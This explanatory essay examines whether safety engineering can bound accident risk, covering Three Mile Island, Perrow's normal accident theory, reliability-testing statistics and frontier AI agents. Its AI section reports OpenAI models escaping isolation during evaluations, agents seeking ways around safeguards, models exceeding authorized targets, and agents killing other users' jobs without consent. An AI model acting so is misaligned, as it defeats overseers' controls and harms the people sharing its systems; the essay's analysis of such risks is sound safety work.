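# Can safety engineering bound the risk of accident-prone technologies, and what should governance target if it cannot?

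## What it means to bound an accident risk

Nuclear reactors, airliners, chemical plants and some laboratories and weapons can do great harm in a single accident. The people responsible for them try to prevent accidents through operational safety engineering, which means making a system safe while building it and running it as intended, with reliable parts, safeguards, procedures, monitoring and training. How much safety this can achieve has been in dispute since the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people operate them. Many engineers, and some researchers who study organizations, think that good design or good management can make these technologies much safer than Perrow's argument implies. The dispute matters in practice when a regulator has to decide whether to believe a claim that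 a technology's accident risk is acceptably low. The early cases involved reactors and aircraft. A recent one is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the agents built on them.

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

Perrow's argument grew out of an accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania. In the plant's Unit 2, water under high pressure carried heat from the reactor core to steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. Shortly after four in the morning, the pumps feeding that separate supply stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that worked the filters' valves while a crew was clearing a clogged filter. Water had leaked into those lines at least twice before. The turbine shut down within two seconds and the reactor within eight. That ended the chain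 reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel kept producing heat at about 6 percent of the earlier rate.

Emergency pumps started up to replace the lost feedwater, but a closed valve on each of their two lines kept the water out of the steam generators. Panel lights showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag hung over one light and the operators missed the other. They took eight minutes to find the problem. Meanwhile, a relief valve had opened on top of the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. The valve was supposed to open, but it then stuck open. The reactor lost more than a third of its cooling water through this valve and a drain line in the first 100 minutes.

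The operators thought the relief valve had closed because the panel indicated that it had. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, traced the error to a cheap fix: after an earlier failure of the same valve, the plant had added an indicator that showed only the signal sent to the valve, not its actual position. The crew also couldn't see how much water covered the core. The vessel around the core had no level gauge because it was always full in normal operation, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, so the staff judged the level from the pressurizer instead. Steam forming in the core was pushing water up into the pressurizer and raising that reading, so the reactor appeared to have too much water when it was running short.

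Two minutes into the accident, high-pressure emergency pumps had begun to pour in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Had they left both running, the accident would have stayed minor. But they had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that would make the pressure hard to control and might damage the system. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had reasoned the same way in September 1977, when they throttled the same kind of pumps, also with a relief valve stuck open. Their reactor was at about 9 percent of capacity, and its core was not damaged. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the Three Mile Island reactor, then pressed for a warning to every plant with this equipment. Colleagues feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressurizer, and the warning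 still had not gone out when the accident happened in March 1979. Perrow adds that the new instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the industry moved back toward the old ones.

The remaining clues had innocent explanations. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the pipe usually ran hot. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, but a shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 lit. When the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water, the operators switched them off to prevent damage. Somebody closed a backup valve at 6:22. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and about half of the core eventually melted. The containment building held, and the roughly two million people in the area received an average radiation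 dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

### System accidents and component failures

Accounts of the accident differ on how many things went wrong and what was most to blame. Eight days after the accident, the Commission's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six possible human, design and mechanical failures. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) lists four and argues that the crew would have easily handled any one of them alone. The presidential commission that investigated the accident blamed the operators most. Consultants to the regulator blamed equipment design, the presentation of information, emergency procedures and training. The sequence of events supports the consultants' view, since the crew relied on their instruments and training, and experts who reached the site were also slow to understand what had happened.

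Perrow's own explanation is that the plant had two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers and operators did not foresee and cannot readily see, such as the link between a leaking valve and a rising water reading. A system is tightly coupled when a disturbance spreads quickly and there is little slack or time to recover. Perrow noted that the steam generators in this reactor design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other firms' designs. A system can have either property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or postpone a decision.

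A system accident, which Perrow also calls a normal accident, results from the unforeseen interaction of several small events. Component failure accidents are far more common. In these, one part fails and the damage follows a predictable path, as when an electrical surge burns out an aircraft's wiring. Engineers can trace that path beforehand and block it with a stronger part, a backup or an inspection, but they cannot do the same for a combination of events they have not foreseen.

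Neither term describes how bad an accident is. Perrow uses "catastrophic potential" for the greatest harm a single accident could do. Three Mile Island was a system accident with no detectable effect on anyone's health. The 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by Perrow's figures, but he does not class it as a system accident because he attributes it to large, avoidable mistakes. A limit on accident risk therefore has to cover ordinary failures as well as system accidents.

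Perrow argues that in a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody foresaw and that defeats the safeguards. In his view, better parts, training and management make such accidents rarer but cannot rule them out. If the system also has catastrophic potential, he concludes that working harder on safety is not enough and that whether to use the system at all comes into question.

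Critics dispute which technologies fit this description, and Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call the conclusion overly pessimistic. A bigger problem for a regulator is that the thesis predicts an accident "sooner or later" without giving a rate. *Normal Accidents* acknowledges this: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains why an accident would be inevitable. A reactor has millions of parts and billions of possible interactions among them, so some billion-to-one coincidence is almost bound to occur. But nobody can list those coincidences, let alone add up their probabilities. Any accident with a constant probability above zero becomes close to certain given enough time, including accidents that nobody worries about, so whether to accept a technology depends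 on how long an accident is likely to take.

### The four parts of a risk bound

A risk bound is an upper limit, supported by evidence, on the probability of a stated accident over a stated amount of use (the exposure).

Much official reassurance leaves out most of what a bound requires. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN General Assembly that nuclear energy was on a par with solar and "safer than every other option", as Lederer (2026) reported in *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*. The comparison may be fair, but it does not specify an accident, a probability or an amount of use, so it does not bound the risk of an accident.

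An estimate of accident risk can change enormously depending on which events count as accidents. In 1981 Perrow counted at least sixteen "serious accidents or near accidents" at American nuclear plants before Three Mile Island, and expected about sixteen more in the next 400 years of plant operation, or one every 25 years of operation. Core melts could be hundreds of times rarer without contradicting his estimate, because the two figures count different events. His forecast is also hard to check, since people can argue indefinitely over what counts as a near accident.

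Exposure is the total use over which accidents can happen, measured in units such as reactor-years, flight hours or tasks done by AI agents. The right unit depends on when the danger arises. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a rate over time for equipment that continuously controls something hazardous, but a probability of failure per demand for an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. For flight controls they suggest a rate per flight, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. An hourly rate measured on long flights would understate the risk to a fleet that flies short ones.

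### Rate times exposure

The expected number of accidents equals the rate times the exposure. The chance of at least one accident is

1 − exp(−rate × exposure),

where exp is the exponential function. To see why, cut the exposure into a great many thin slices, each with the same tiny chance of an accident. An accident-free record requires every slice to pass safely, and multiplying all those near-certainties together gives exp(−rate × exposure). Whatever is left over is the chance of one accident or more. The formula assumes that the rate stays constant and that one accident does not change the odds of the next. Neither holds exactly for reactors, where an accident leads to new rules and equipment, but the formula is good enough to show what a claimed rate amounts to.

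The IAEA (2026) listed 415 reactors in operation in January 2026 and another 23 in suspended operation, roughly 440 in all. If each had an average of one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years, a single plant would have a 0.4 percent chance of a melt over 40 years. The whole fleet would average 0.044 melts a year, or about one every 23 years.

| Reactors | Core melts per reactor-year | Average interval between melts | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
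|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 1 in 10,000 | 23 years | 73% |
| 880 | 1 in 10,000 | 11 years | 93% |
| 880 | 1 in 20,000 | 23 years | 73% |
| 440 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,270 years | 1.3% |

If the fleet doubles, the rate per reactor must therefore halve to keep the number of accidents the same. The IAEA considers growth on that scale likely. Its September 2026 projections put world nuclear capacity in 2060 at between 696 and 1,284 gigawatts, up from 377 at the end of 2025, as Liu and Meng (2026) reported for Xinhua in *报告：全球核电装机容量到2060年可能增长两倍*. Reactor-years could grow faster than capacity because many new reactors may be small. *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the high projection includes 284 gigawatts from small modular reactors, which means about 950 to 1,140 of them. If the other 1,000 gigawatts came from reactors of today's average size,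 the world would have more than 2,000 reactors, about five times as many as now, and the melt rate per reactor would have to fall about fivefold to hold the interval at 23 years. A small reactor contains less fuel than a large one, though, so a regulator would also have to restate which accident the bound covers.

Aviation sets far stricter targets, but there too the risk adds up over many flight hours. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Their estimate implies 100 million flight hours in total, or some 3,300 per aircraft per year. It covers only one critical system, and an aircraft has many. With ten systems at the same rate, the fleet's chance of at least one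 catastrophic failure rises to about 63 percent.

### Being safe and being shown to be safe

A system can meet its reliability target without anyone being able to know that it does. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish achieving a level of reliability from validating it, and they found that requirements for complex software often went further beyond what engineers could validate than beyond what they could achieve. Suppose one flight control system fails once in a billion hours and another fails once in a million. In 10,000 hours of realistic tests, the first will almost certainly run without a failure, and the second will do so 99 times in 100. Passing such a test would do little to help an airline tell which system it had bought.

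This is why evidence belongs in the definition of a bound. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing their argument two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, put more weight on confidence. They argue that a claimed failure rate means little unless it comes with a statement of how sure one can be of it. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a reactor design melts down no more than once in a million reactor-years, but thinks the rate could be once in a thousand reactor-years if that is wrong. Averaged over both possibilities, the risk is about one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 percent chance that the assessor is wrong.

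Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect prefer not to attach probabilities to design faults, because they consider the numbers unobtainable and think that demanding them invites self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that even choosing between two sets of good practices is a question about probability, since the choice depends on which gives better assurance that accidents will be infrequent enough. Anyone who has to approve a whole fleet will find this hard to avoid, because the expected number of accidents grows with the fleet's exposure whether or not anyone has estimated the accident rate. The engineers' warning still applies to any estimate that lacks evidence.

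Anyone assessing a safety claim therefore has to decide whether the evidence supports the claimed probability, for this accident, at the exposure now planned. If it does not, they have to decide what to regulate instead. Littlewood and Strigini saw three honest options for systems whose requirements nobody can verify: keep them out of service, deploy them and admit that confidence in their safety is limited, or set a weaker requirement and defend it openly as a political judgment about acceptable risk. A regulator can also limit how much harm one accident can do, how widely people use the technology, or how powerful a version anyone may build, rather than regulate the accident rate.

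## Deciding whether a technology is prone to system accidents

Perrow placed technologies on a chart with two axes. One runs from linear interactions, in which a failure spreads along a path people expect and can follow, to complex interactions. The other runs from loose to tight coupling. He expects system accidents where interactions are complex and coupling is tight. *Accidents, Normal* lists the signs that put a system at one end of an axis or the other, which an assessor can use to place a technology on the chart.

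### Placing a system on the chart

The assessor first decides what counts as the system, such as one reactor or a whole plant, and then asks the same questions about everything in it.

| Axis | Question | Toward system accidents | Away from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Do different functions share a component or sit close together? | Yes | No, each has its own parts and space |
| Complexity | How do operators learn the system's condition? | They infer it from indirect readings | They observe it directly |
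| Complexity | Do later stages affect earlier ones? | Often, through feedback loops | Rarely |
| Complexity | Do the controls affect one another? | Yes | No, each has a single purpose |
| Complexity | How well do people understand the process? | Partly | Thoroughly |
| Coupling | Can the process wait? | No | Yes |
| Coupling | Can operators change the order of steps, or the method? | No | Yes |
| Coupling | How much slack is there in supplies, equipment and staff? | Little | Enough to absorb a failure |
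| Coupling | What can replace a failed part? | Only the backups that designers provided | Whatever is at hand |

A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one has a feedback loop, so a fault late in the process can cause trouble at the start. On an assembly line, by contrast, a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Three Mile Island showed that people may understand little of their own plant. The operators thought the pipes for radioactive waste led to one tank, but they led to another, which overflowed. Perrow reports that scientists on the presidential commission could not make out parts of the plumbing even with a chart.

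Perrow classifies nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and space missions as both complex and tightly coupled, the combination he considers dangerous. He classifies dams and power grids as tightly coupled but linear, though he places grids nearer the middle of the scale between linear and complex. Research firms and universities are complex but loosely coupled. He treats mining and most manufacturing as linear, and considers the usual accident there a preventable component failure.

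These positions can change, and designs within one industry can differ. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. Canada's CANDU reactors are reportedly more forgiving than the American designs that developed from naval reactors, though less efficient. An assessor therefore has to classify a particular design operating at a particular scale and speed, and then ask separately how much harm one accident could do.

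### Why the chart is hard to test

Neither axis has a unit, and the article gives no rule for weighing one answer against another. Perrow placed the technologies by judgment, and other specialists judge differently. Dulac and colleagues, for instance, hold that organizations often cited as evidence against Perrow ran loosely coupled systems. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, found that the arguments on both sides had barely changed over the years and that critics blamed imprecise core concepts. Perrow cites the results of one attempt at measurement, by Wolf and Berniker in the petroleum industry, as support. But a scale that ranks refineries against each other can't be used to compare a refinery with a reactor or a computer network.

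Accident records do not settle the matter either. Silvast and Kelman (*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, 2013) argue that a system may have a normal accident tomorrow however long it has run without one, and that an analyst can often define the system so that a given event either was or was not a normal accident. Near misses are just as ambiguous, because an operator can cite one as proof that the safeguards held, and a critic as proof that they almost failed. Perrow himself wrote that after close study one can always say "it was just luck that saved it from being worse."

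Perrow's theory could still be testable if he accepted that a system grows safer with time in service. Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia had objected that neither his theory nor its main rival, which holds that well-run organizations can avoid such accidents, could be falsified, and they tried to reconcile the two by taking time into account. According to their 2009 paper, *Reconciliation can lead to better application*, Perrow rejected this, answering that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has operated and that good practices do not make normal accidents avoidable. Yet his encyclopedia article observes that almost all the systems that began as both complex and tightly coupled found ways to become more linear or more loosely coupled. The two statements are compatible if these changes come from redesign and not from age alone. In that case, an assessor learns more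 from a list of what engineers have changed than from the number of years without an accident.

The theory faced something like a test on 1 January 2000, when many computers and embedded chips could have misread the date. Perrow had worried that the failures would set each other off. Many systems did fail, including cash machines and some power plant equipment, but the failures stayed isolated. He credited the repairs made beforehand, and also conceded that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought." He then narrowed the theory to single, hard-wired systems such as a plant or an aircraft. That is a reasonable lesson to draw, but it means an expert had misjudged the coupling of a very large system in advance and kept the theory by changing its scope.

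Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory to people who design and run technology because, they argue, society does not act as though it were true, even if it is a truism. Their argument is a fair reason to use the chart to find weaknesses.

### The dispute over Three Mile Island

The choice of boundary affects the explanation of even the theory's best-known example, the accident at Three Mile Island. To operators in the control room, the accident was a baffling combination of faults, but others in the industry already knew about the problem and had not told the plant. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, takes the industry-wide view and concludes that management failures, especially failures to communicate, readily explain the accident.

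The warnings were specific. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote a long memo that anticipated the operators' mistake with the emergency pumps. The regulator had the memo in November 1977. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later that it had already considered these matters. The Davis-Besse event also began almost exactly like the later accident, according to the introduction to *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (2014) by Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty at Davis-Besse at the time. The Babcock & Wilcox engineers who wanted to alert other plants had to get their memo past the customer service side of the company. After months of silence, a colleague asked the responsible manager about it at the water cooler. The manager said something like "no problem" and hurried off to a meeting, leaving the colleague unsure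 whether he meant that the pressurizer would not overfill or that the core would stay covered.

Perrow had answered this kind of criticism twenty years earlier. American utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody had a workable system for analyzing them. The manager told investigators that the memo had been a low priority because new safety standards had created more urgent work for his office. Perrow accepted this explanation. He thought that a warning stands out only after an accident, when people know which one mattered, and that linking every plant, laboratory and supplier more closely would overwhelm them all with signals. Even a crew that had read the memo would have had to decide whether to cut back the pumps before they could know what kind of leak they had.

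This reply explains how a sensible organization can overlook one memo among thousands. It explains less well how one could overlook an event that had already happened at a similar plant and that the manufacturer's own engineers had pursued for more than a year. Perrow also describes the quintessential system accident as one in which nobody did anything seriously wrong, but he writes that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He excludes Chernobyl and the space shuttle *Challenger* from his category for the same reason he excludes Bhopal. By that standard, Hopkins seems right about Three Mile Island.

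In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined and that it has very little relevance to policy. The first two points are strong, but the third does not follow from them, because a rare kind of accident matters a great deal if it can kill thousands of people. Better communication would have prevented the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, but that does not show that managers would catch the next combination of faults, which may come without an earlier warning like the incident at Davis-Besse. An assessor can accept Hopkins's account of the accident and still use Perrow's questions to find where people will struggle to understand a warning or have little time to act on it.

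### Where frontier AI belongs

Researchers applied Perrow's ideas to AI well before AI agents were common. Matthijs Maas argued in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018) that even narrow AI applications often run inside opaque, tightly coupled networks, where a failure can spread quickly and be hard to contain or even detect. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Federico Bianchi, Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy considered AI systems already highly complex and expected them to become tightly coupled as different algorithms began to interact directly.

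That was a good description of what was missing in 2023. Someone who asked a chatbot a question usually read the answer before acting on it, and could check it, ignore it or ask again. A chatbot used this way is hard to understand but loosely coupled, so it is closer to a research firm than to a reactor. An agent removes much of that slack because it acts on its own output, for example by editing a file, sending a message or placing an order. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, while interactions among agents could come to outnumber those that involve people. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warns that interacting agents would create dependencies that are hard to understand and make the cascading effects of cyber incidents harder to predict.

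In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot" and concluded that safeguards have to work at the speed of the agents.

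Another, less visible source of complexity is that many agents are copies of one model. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that when one copy misbehaves in some situation, others in the same situation are likely to do the same. He also expects trouble when many agents share a setting, such as a company's code base, because a single feature of it could affect them all at once. In Perrow's terms, the model and the setting are shared components.

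*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how such a connection can stay hidden. In its experiment, agents in groups of nine chose between services, and a group could complete at most eight tasks. In some groups all nine agents received the same number in their instructions, while in others each agent received a different one. Both arrangements used the same collection of numbers and complete prompts, and only the grouping changed. Agents running on two of the models, Sol and Gemini, picked each service at nearly the same rate either way, but groups whose members shared a number completed markedly fewer tasks. An inspector who tested these agents one at a time could not have predicted the difference.

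### Group outcomes when each user has an agent

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on ordinary work. It used 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource. Researchers shared an overnight computing budget, programmers shared a queue for merging code before a deadline, patients shared a clinic's full calendar, and friends shared a food order or a booking. In each scenario, the study compared a coordinator, a single agent serving everybody, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages. The study tested up to five models and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

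The coordinators did better in all four settings. In the group orders and bookings, a coordinator honored one user's specific request about twice as often as a team did. The other three settings gave these averages for two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, where the teams could exchange messages:

| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Team (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
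|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Code queue | Share of the best achievable value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

Much of this looks like complexity in Perrow's sense, because the group failed at requests that its members could handle on their own. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, although runs with such interference usually scored higher. Communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5 percent of the time when they could send messages and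 81.0 percent when they could not but could still read shared patient notes.

The group orders and bookings are better evidence of tight coupling. In 94 to 99 percent of the runs that ended in a committed order or booking, the user's request had been sent to the agent that made the commitment. But the request was in that agent's working context in only 47 to 67 percent of these runs, because an agent could commit before a waiting message came into view. The final order or booking met the request 56 to 68 percent of the time when the request was in view, and 19 to 36 percent when it was not. A rule that blocks checkout until the agent has read its messages is a simple form of decoupling. In reruns of failed cases, Opus 5 teams met the request 73.1 percent of the time with this rule and 45.5 percent without it, while Sonnet 5 teams met it 62.3 percent of the time with the rule and 30.3 percent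 without it.

None of these failures was a catastrophe, and the researchers made the resources scarce on purpose, so the percentages are not accident rates. The failures were also avoidable. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above their coordinator's score. But a remedy that worked in one setting could fail in another. Adding a lead agent improved Claude teams of every size that shared a computing budget, while giving a lead sole control of the checkout barely helped the group orders. Designers could repair each failure once they had found it, as the nuclear industry tried to do after Three Mile Island. The experiments do not show how many other such combinations exist in settings that nobody has studied.

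On this evidence, agents that share infrastructure and can take actions that are hard to undo belong in or near the dangerous corner, while a chatbot whose user checks its answers does not, even if both run on the same model.

### Parts that pursue goals

Perrow's chart does not distinguish parts that pursue goals from parts that do not. Unlike a valve, an agent that meets an obstacle may search for a way around it, and a more capable agent will find more ways. Safeguards can then fail one after another without an unlucky coincidence, because the same agent is trying to get around all of them.

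This reverses the meaning of some of the signs in the chart. Perrow counts alternative methods and improvised substitutes as marks of loose coupling because they help people recover from a failure. He even hoped that large systems would prove resilient because operators and customers discover paths that engineers never planned. Agents can discover such paths too, which helps when an agent is doing what its users want but makes it harder to contain when it isn't. An assessor therefore has to ask who benefits from an agent's flexibility before counting it in the system's favor.

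The boundary of the system is also harder to draw for AI than for a nuclear reactor. A reactor has a fence, and its operators are distinct from its equipment. An AI model may run as thousands of copies in different companies, and an agent can be a component, an operator and a monitor of other agents at once. Anderson argues that safety often doesn't carry over from individuals to groups, so a group of agents may be dangerous even if no member is. If he is right, a developer who assesses a single agent has drawn the boundary too tightly for most of the ways people will use it.

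The July 2026 incident was an accident in the sense that matters for responsibility, because the organization running the system did not intend the harm and had a duty to prevent it. Some would reject the word "accident" for what such systems do, and this incident is hard to name. It was an intrusion from Hugging Face's side, but OpenAI describes dangerous actions "that no human directed." Misuse is clearly not an accident, because people intend the harm, as when a hacking group used Claude in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

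The word "accident" is misleading if it suggests chance. An agent that has found a gap in the safeguards may use it again or tell other agents about it, so one failure can make the next more likely within hours. Multiplying the failure rate by exposure then no longer gives the risk. A risk bound for agents therefore has to cover both ordinary failures and deliberate attempts by the system to get past its safeguards, as a security assessment would for a human attacker.

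## Working out how much testing a risk limit requires

The most direct way to support a risk bound is to run the system many times and count the failures. For a rare accident, the count will usually be zero, but zero failures in a hundred trials is much weaker evidence than zero in a million. A short calculation gives the risk limit that a given number of trials without failure can support, and the number of trials needed to support a regulator's limit.

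### The rule of three

Assume that a system has the same chance p of failing in every trial, and that no trial affects another. The chance of passing n trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the luckier a clean run would have to be. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

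p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three says how to set the limit: if a system completes n trials without a failure, an assessor can be 95 percent confident that it fails at most about 3/n of the time. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit is one failure in 1,000 trials. A system that failed exactly that often would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of passing. For 99 percent confidence, 4.6 replaces 3. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the results for industrial safety systems. If a shutdown system may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, it has to work 30,000 times without a failure for 95 percent confidence and 46,000 times for 99 percent.

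A tester who sees one failure can still support the same claim, but the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so they need nearly 60 percent more trials. This holds only if nobody changes the system afterwards. Repairing the fault creates a new system, and its trial count starts again from zero.

The rule also implies that the testing required is proportional to the amount of use a risk limit covers. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the chance of an accident during some period of use is below 1 percent takes about 300 times that much use without an accident.

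### Ten billion hours of flight software

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take for aircraft controls that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails once every 10 billion hours on average, so a tester would wait about that long to see one failure.

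| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow testing of more than ten copies. They also pointed out that stopping at the first failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate. A failure-free run long enough for the rule of three would take three times as long, or about 340,000 years with ten copies.

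Computing is much cheaper now, and a million simulated copies would complete 10 billion hours in about 14 months. But engineers would need separate evidence that the simulator produced every dangerous combination of weather, sensor faults and pilot actions about as often as it occurs in real flight, including combinations that nobody has yet seen.

Developers also fix the faults they find, so failures become rarer as testing goes on. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement to predict how often the latest version will fail. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment. One program had failed on 98 percent of inputs after its developers removed one bug, and on 0.08 percent after they removed six. On the fitted curve, each bug caused failures about a quarter as often as the one before it.

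Flight software that processes ten inputs a second can fail on no more than about three inputs in a quadrillion if it is to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement. The fitted curve reaches that rate after developers remove 23 bugs, but the 23rd would cause a failure only once in about 107 trillion inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, finding it would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. All these figures assume that a curve fitted to the first few bugs still holds for the rarest ones, which nobody could check. Running several separately written versions of the program does not avoid the problem unless engineers can show that the versions fail independently.

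### Systems that act rarely

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that seldom have to act and that testers can run much faster than they operate in service. In a ten-hour mission, software that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 inputs, while software that reads one an hour handles ten. Software that reads inputs less often can therefore meet the same requirement with a much higher chance of failure per input, which takes fewer tests to check. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second to 32 years at one an hour, 16 months at one a day and 16 days at one a month.

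Real test times would be longer, because slow systems usually do more work on each input and something has to check every answer. Checking can take up nearly all the time. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test setup at a British defence laboratory that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, when each core could have run about a million a second without the checking.

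Even at the slower speed, 32 cores could try every possible input to a small program within a day. The program in Ashmore's example takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, which makes about 134 million combinations. A tester who has tried them all doesn't need the rule of three, because no untested input remains. The tests still only check the program against its written requirements, which Ashmore notes may be wrong.

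An emergency shutdown system can come close to these conditions because it performs a single function and is rarely needed. An AI agent is at the other extreme because it accepts almost any text as input, and judging whether it did harm during a long task is much harder than comparing two numbers.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini put the same difficulty in a form that is easier to apply to a system already in service. In their 1993 paper they assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the assessor begins with no reason to favor one rate over another. After t hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another s hours is then

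t / (t + s).

The formula comes from averaging the chance of survival, exp(−rate × s), over all possible rates, with each rate weighted by exp(−rate × t), the chance that it would have produced the clean record. When s equals t, the average is one half, so ten thousand hours without a failure give about even odds of another ten thousand. To be 99 percent sure of a million hours without a failure, an assessor would need a clean record of 99 million hours.

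After a clean test of 1,000 hours, the formula gives a 0.1 percent chance of surviving a million more. This figure reflects how little evidence the test provides about so long a period, and is not a forecast that the system will fail. An assessor may have other reasons for optimism, such as a simple design or a good record with similar equipment, and these count in the calculation as extra failure-free hours added to t. If the claim needs 99 million hours and the test supplied 1,000, almost all of the confidence has to come from these other reasons, so a regulator should focus on them.

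### An illustrative AI service

In an illustrative example, a company's agents complete 100 million tasks a day, and a regulator will accept one catastrophe per century. The agents complete about 3.65 trillion tasks in a century, so the limit is one catastrophe per 3.65 trillion tasks. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that the agents meet this limit takes about three times that many tasks without a catastrophe. That is about 11 trillion tasks, or 300 years of service.

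Handling more tasks would not shorten the 300 years. A service with twice as many tasks would gather evidence twice as fast, but it would also have to be twice as safe per task to meet the same limit. If the only evidence is the service's own record, showing that catastrophes happen at most once in a given period always takes about three such periods without a catastrophe.

Tests before release could run faster, but not fast enough. A million test tasks without a catastrophe would not rule out a rate of 3 in a million, which in this service would mean 300 catastrophes a day. Nobody would expect that many, but the reasons would have to come from something other than the tests. Running all 11 trillion tasks as tests would cost $110 billion at one cent each, not counting the cost of checking the results.

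The same arithmetic applies to the zero-failure results that AI companies publish. In an evaluation informed by the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. Thirty trials would be enough to show that the newer model did better on this test. But 300 trials without a failure support a limit no lower than 1 percent, and supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure.

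### When more trials do not help

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use and that testers notice every failure. If testers catch only half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

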